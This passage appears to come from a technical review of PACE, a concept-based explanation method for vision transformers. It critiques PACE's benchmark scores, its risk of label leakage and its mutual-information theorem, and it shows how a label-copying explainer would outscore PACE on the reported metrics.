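| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
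| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

PACE has the best average on all three measures. Its average faithfulness is 0.72, against 0.64 for saliency. That lead comes mostly from Flower, and the two methods tie on Cars. PACE's lead in sparsity comes from Color, where it scored 0.97. On the photographs alone, LIME has a slightly higher average sparsity than PACE (0.54 against 0.53), and it leads on both Flower and Cars (0.52 against 0.49 on Cars).

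A score of 0.50 on Cars means that PACE's concept vector leads to a different label from the transformer's for half of the photographs. Wang and colleagues call this score very high because there are 196 classes, and guessing would be right only about 0.5% of the time. But a linear classifier on the class token could reach 1.00, since the transformer itself produces the label that way. The experiment also lacks a control with 100 random directions.

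PACE's measured faithfulness also depends on the classifier that turns concepts into labels. Kumar and Ahuja define a faithfulness measure by its surrogate, which computes a prediction from the explanation, and by how it compares that prediction with the model's output. In *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026), the conference version of their paper, they object that complex surrogates let a method report high faithfulness even when its explanations do not clearly lead to the model's output. On CUB, PACE's surrogate has 100 × 200 = 20,000 weights. A reader who looks at θ doesn't see these weights and could hardly use them. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the regression with a neural network to measure non-linear faithfulness, but this would strengthen the objection.

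Stability is PACE's clearest success. Its scores range from 0.05 to 0.20 (lower is better), while the best competing method on each dataset scored between 0.35 and 0.48. Once trained, PACE gives the same result every time, so some of its lead over SHAP and LIME may come from their sampling noise. Averaging the scores of 100 SHAP runs and 10 LIME runs does not remove the noise within each run.

The altered copies come from a procedure used in contrastive learning, which trains networks to match different versions of an image. It usually crops images at random and changes their colours. If a crop cuts off the albatross's wing, a faithful explanation should change, so a score close to zero isn't automatically good. It would also help to know how far apart the vectors of different photographs are. If two unrelated birds differed by only 0.10, a change of 0.05 between copies of one bird would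 be large.

It is also unclear what makes PACE so stable. The proof of the paper's theorem assumes that the weights in the copy term lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, Sₖ can shift the exponent for a patch by at most 1/197, or about 0.005. Most of the stability would then have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from averaging over so many patches. The paper doesn't test PACE without the copy term.

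To show what the concepts mean, Wang and colleagues display the three or five patches whose embeddings lie closest to each centre. On Color, the top four concepts match the four colours. They labelled the top concepts for the crested auklet, a seabird, as orange beak, grey feather, and rocks or moss, and those for the rusty blackbird as rusty feather, tail, and grass or branch. They describe such concepts as crucial for classifying the birds, but nobody removed the rocks or the grass to see whether the label changed, so the vectors support only the weaker claim that the concepts are common in photographs with that label.

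### CRAFT's scores and its "Partial" rating

CRAFT's faithfulness scores on the photographs are close to chance, which is suspiciously low for a method that computes its concept strengths from the model's activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that even random directions can preserve most of the information needed to predict a class.

Part of the reason may be how CRAFT builds its dictionaries. Wang and colleagues note that CRAFT requires training for each class. If they ran it that way, concept 1 might be "wing" for the albatross and "sand" for the gull, and a single regression across all classes would treat the two as the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because separate dictionaries should still leave some statistical trace of the class. CRAFT also requires non-negative activations, which ViT-Base does not produce, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled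 this. The scores are poor evidence about CRAFT's concepts until someone runs it with one dictionary for all classes.

The "Partial" rating for multi-level structure is easier to defend, because CRAFT has no set of concepts that all classes share. Wang and colleagues give a different reason, that CRAFT offers no insight at the dataset level. But CRAFT ranks the importance of its concepts for a whole class, and PACE's own explanations include no such measure.

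The formal definition also requires a spread for every concept, so shared concepts alone would not earn a "Full" rating. This requirement suits PACE in particular. A sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for the whole dataset would fail it, because its concepts are directions with no spread.

### Recovering a label that the explainer already had

PACE receives the predicted label as an input, and the faithfulness test measures how well a classifier can recover that label from θ. If the label influenced θ strongly enough, PACE could pass the test regardless of what its concepts represented. Researchers call this problem label leakage or encoding.

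Researchers first studied encoding in methods that select a few input features, where the choice of features can reveal the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that this can happen when one network learns to select features and another learns to predict from them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite an example with handwritten digits. The method selected one black background pixel, which predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy because the method chose a different position for each digit.

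Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if learning that the method selected certain features changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage similarly.

One of Puli and colleagues' examples uses three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. An explanation that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 lets a reader predict the label with 90% accuracy. A reader who knew only the value of a would be right 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%). The other 20 points come from the choice of which bit to show, which reveals c without showing it. They prove that ROAR, the test that retrains a model without the selected features, gives this explanation the best possible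 score.

Tests designed to detect encoding can also miss it. EVAL-X scores an explanation with a model trained on randomly masked inputs, so that the model can't learn a code from the selections. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selects words from film reviews purely to signal a chosen label. EVAL-X accuracy rose with the number of selected words until it equalled the ordinary accuracy of 92.5%. Puli and colleagues explain that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but if explanations have to be short, one that encodes can outscore one that doesn't.

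Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that an explainer with access to the true label can make that label look more predictable than the complete input allows. An explainer that uses the model's predicted label can't do this on average, because the prediction comes from the input. It can still make the predicted class look too certain by leaving out the evidence against it. PACE uses the predicted label, so it doesn't leak the true one. But the predicted label is also the target of the recovery test, so PACE receives the test's answer as an input.

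The label's effect on θ depends on the size of the label weights. The theorem's proof assumes that every ηₙₖ lies between −1 and 1. Fₖ then lies between −2 and 2, and dividing it by J = 197 gives a shift in the exponent of at most about 0.01. If a patch belongs equally to two concepts, and the label raises one exponent and lowers the other by this maximum, the split changes from 50:50 to about 50.5:49.5. At average attention, the maximum shift is equivalent to a change of 4 in the squared distance Dⱼₖ. For embeddings that follow a concept's Gaussian distribution, that distance has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39, so the label's effect is much smaller than the ordinary variation.

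Under these bounds there would be little leakage, but the label term could also do little to improve faithfulness. PACE's 0.56 on CUB would come almost entirely from the patch embeddings, which already contain a lot of information about the class.

One reason not to rely on the bounds is that repeated updates can magnify a small push, because the digamma function gives extra weight to whichever concept is ahead. If all patches fit two concepts equally well and α is negligible, the strongest label push takes one concept from 50% to 98% in six rounds of the printed updates. Real embeddings will rarely be so evenly balanced.

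The other reason is that training may not keep the weights within the bounds. With 200 classes, the bounds would prevent PACE's label model from giving the predicted label a probability above 3.6%, which is a strange restriction for a term that is supposed to recover that label. If the weights are larger, the label term could contribute more to faithfulness and also leak more.

The label may also reach θ through the class token, which seems to be counted as one of the 197 patches. The token's final embedding determines the label, and it contributes to θ in proportion to the token's attention weight on itself. This contribution does not correspond to any location in the image.

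The label term acts on the equal-weight average of the patch probabilities, but the regression uses θ, which is computed with attention weights. Training could therefore improve the link between the label and the plain average without improving the link between the label and θ.

Running PACE without the label and repeating the regression would measure the leak. Wang and colleagues do not report doing this, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of PACE.

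### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. The theorem states that

objective ≤ I(e; θ, φ) + I(ŷ; φ) + I(φ; φ′) + constant,

where φ′ holds the patch concepts of the altered copy. They conclude that maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising the three kinds of information, and that PACE's explanations are therefore informative, faithful and stable.

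The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the constant is zero and one explanation has an objective of −5 and total information of 2, while another has an objective of −3 and total information of 1. Both satisfy the inequality, but the explanation with the higher objective contains less information.

An inequality of this kind provides a minimum, because the information must be at least the objective minus the constant. Whether it is useful depends on the constant, and the proof doesn't give one for the label term. The proof first shows that this term is at most the sum of ŷₙφ̄ₖ over all classes and concepts, where ŷₙ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 otherwise, and φ̄ₖ is the average probability of concept k. That sum is 1 for every image and every explanation. With a constant of 1, the inequality therefore holds even for explanations that contain no information about the label, and the minimum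 is never above zero.

A standard result from information theory gives a better one:

I(ŷ; φ) ≥ H(ŷ) + average log-probability of the predicted label.

H(ŷ) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the explanation. For 200 equally common labels, it is ln 200 ≈ 5.3. If PACE's label model reached an average log-probability of −1, the patch concepts would contain at least 4.3 of the possible 5.3 units of information about the label. The label part of the theorem is therefore nontrivial, but it guarantees only that the label can be read from the explanation. An explanation that simply repeats the label contains all 5.3 units.

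### An explainer that copies the label

Such an explainer is easy to build. It has one concept per class and returns a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 everywhere else. For CUB, 199 of the vector's 200 entries are zero, so the sparsity is 0.995. The prediction can be recovered perfectly from the vector, which changes only when altering the image changes the prediction. The relative change is then √2 ≈ 1.41, so the explainer's average stability score is lower, and so better, than PACE's 0.05 as long as the alterations change no more than 3.5% of the predictions.

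PACE uses fewer concepts, but the copier can be changed to use even fewer. Twenty-one concepts form 210 pairs, so each of the 200 classes can have its own pair, with both concepts at strength 0.5. A linear classifier still recovers every label, because the right pair scores 1 and any other pair scores at most 0.5.

| Score on CUB | PACE | Copier, one concept per class | Copier, two concepts per class |
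|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stability | 0.05 | 0 if the label stays the same | 0 if the label stays the same |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Number of concepts | 100 | 200 | 21 |

The copier can also have a full multi-level structure. In the version with one concept per class, it gives every patch the same vector as the image. For each concept, it reports the mean and covariance of the patch embeddings from all images with the corresponding label. All three levels then exist and agree exactly, but the explanation for a photograph classified as an albatross only restates that classification and gives no reason for it.

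PACE is probably much better than a copier that assigns one concept to every patch of an albatross photograph, because the embedding term in PACE's objective requires the concepts to account for differences between patches. The copier would do badly on that term. But none of the five scores measures how well concepts account for these differences, so a comparison based on the scores would favour the copier.

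Explainers could still copy the label if it were withheld from them. An explainer that receives the class token can compute the label with one linear map. Ghiasi and colleagues could also read the correct class from most individual patch embeddings, without the class token. The criteria therefore have to include requirements that a copied label can't meet.

One requirement is that the explanation should distinguish images with the same label. An albatross in flight over the sea and an albatross on a nest should have different concept vectors, and those differences should help predict how their patch embeddings differ. Formally, I(e; θ | ŷ), the information θ provides about the embeddings once the label is known, should be well above zero, whereas for the copier it is exactly zero. In practice, one could report how much more of the embedding variance is explained by θ than by the label.

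The explanation should also change when someone removes a concept from the image, even if the label stays the same. This change would count against it in the stability score, so the score should apply only to alterations that leave the relevant content in place.

Neither requirement ensures that the model uses the concepts. Checking that requires changing them and rerunning the model, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does for sparse autoencoders. On a standard ViT-B/16, resetting the selected concepts to their median strengths removed 99.6% of the class score, averaged over different numbers of concepts. Resetting random ones removed 78.1%, so such a test needs a random control. To be tested this way, PACE would also need to learn its concepts at an earlier layer.
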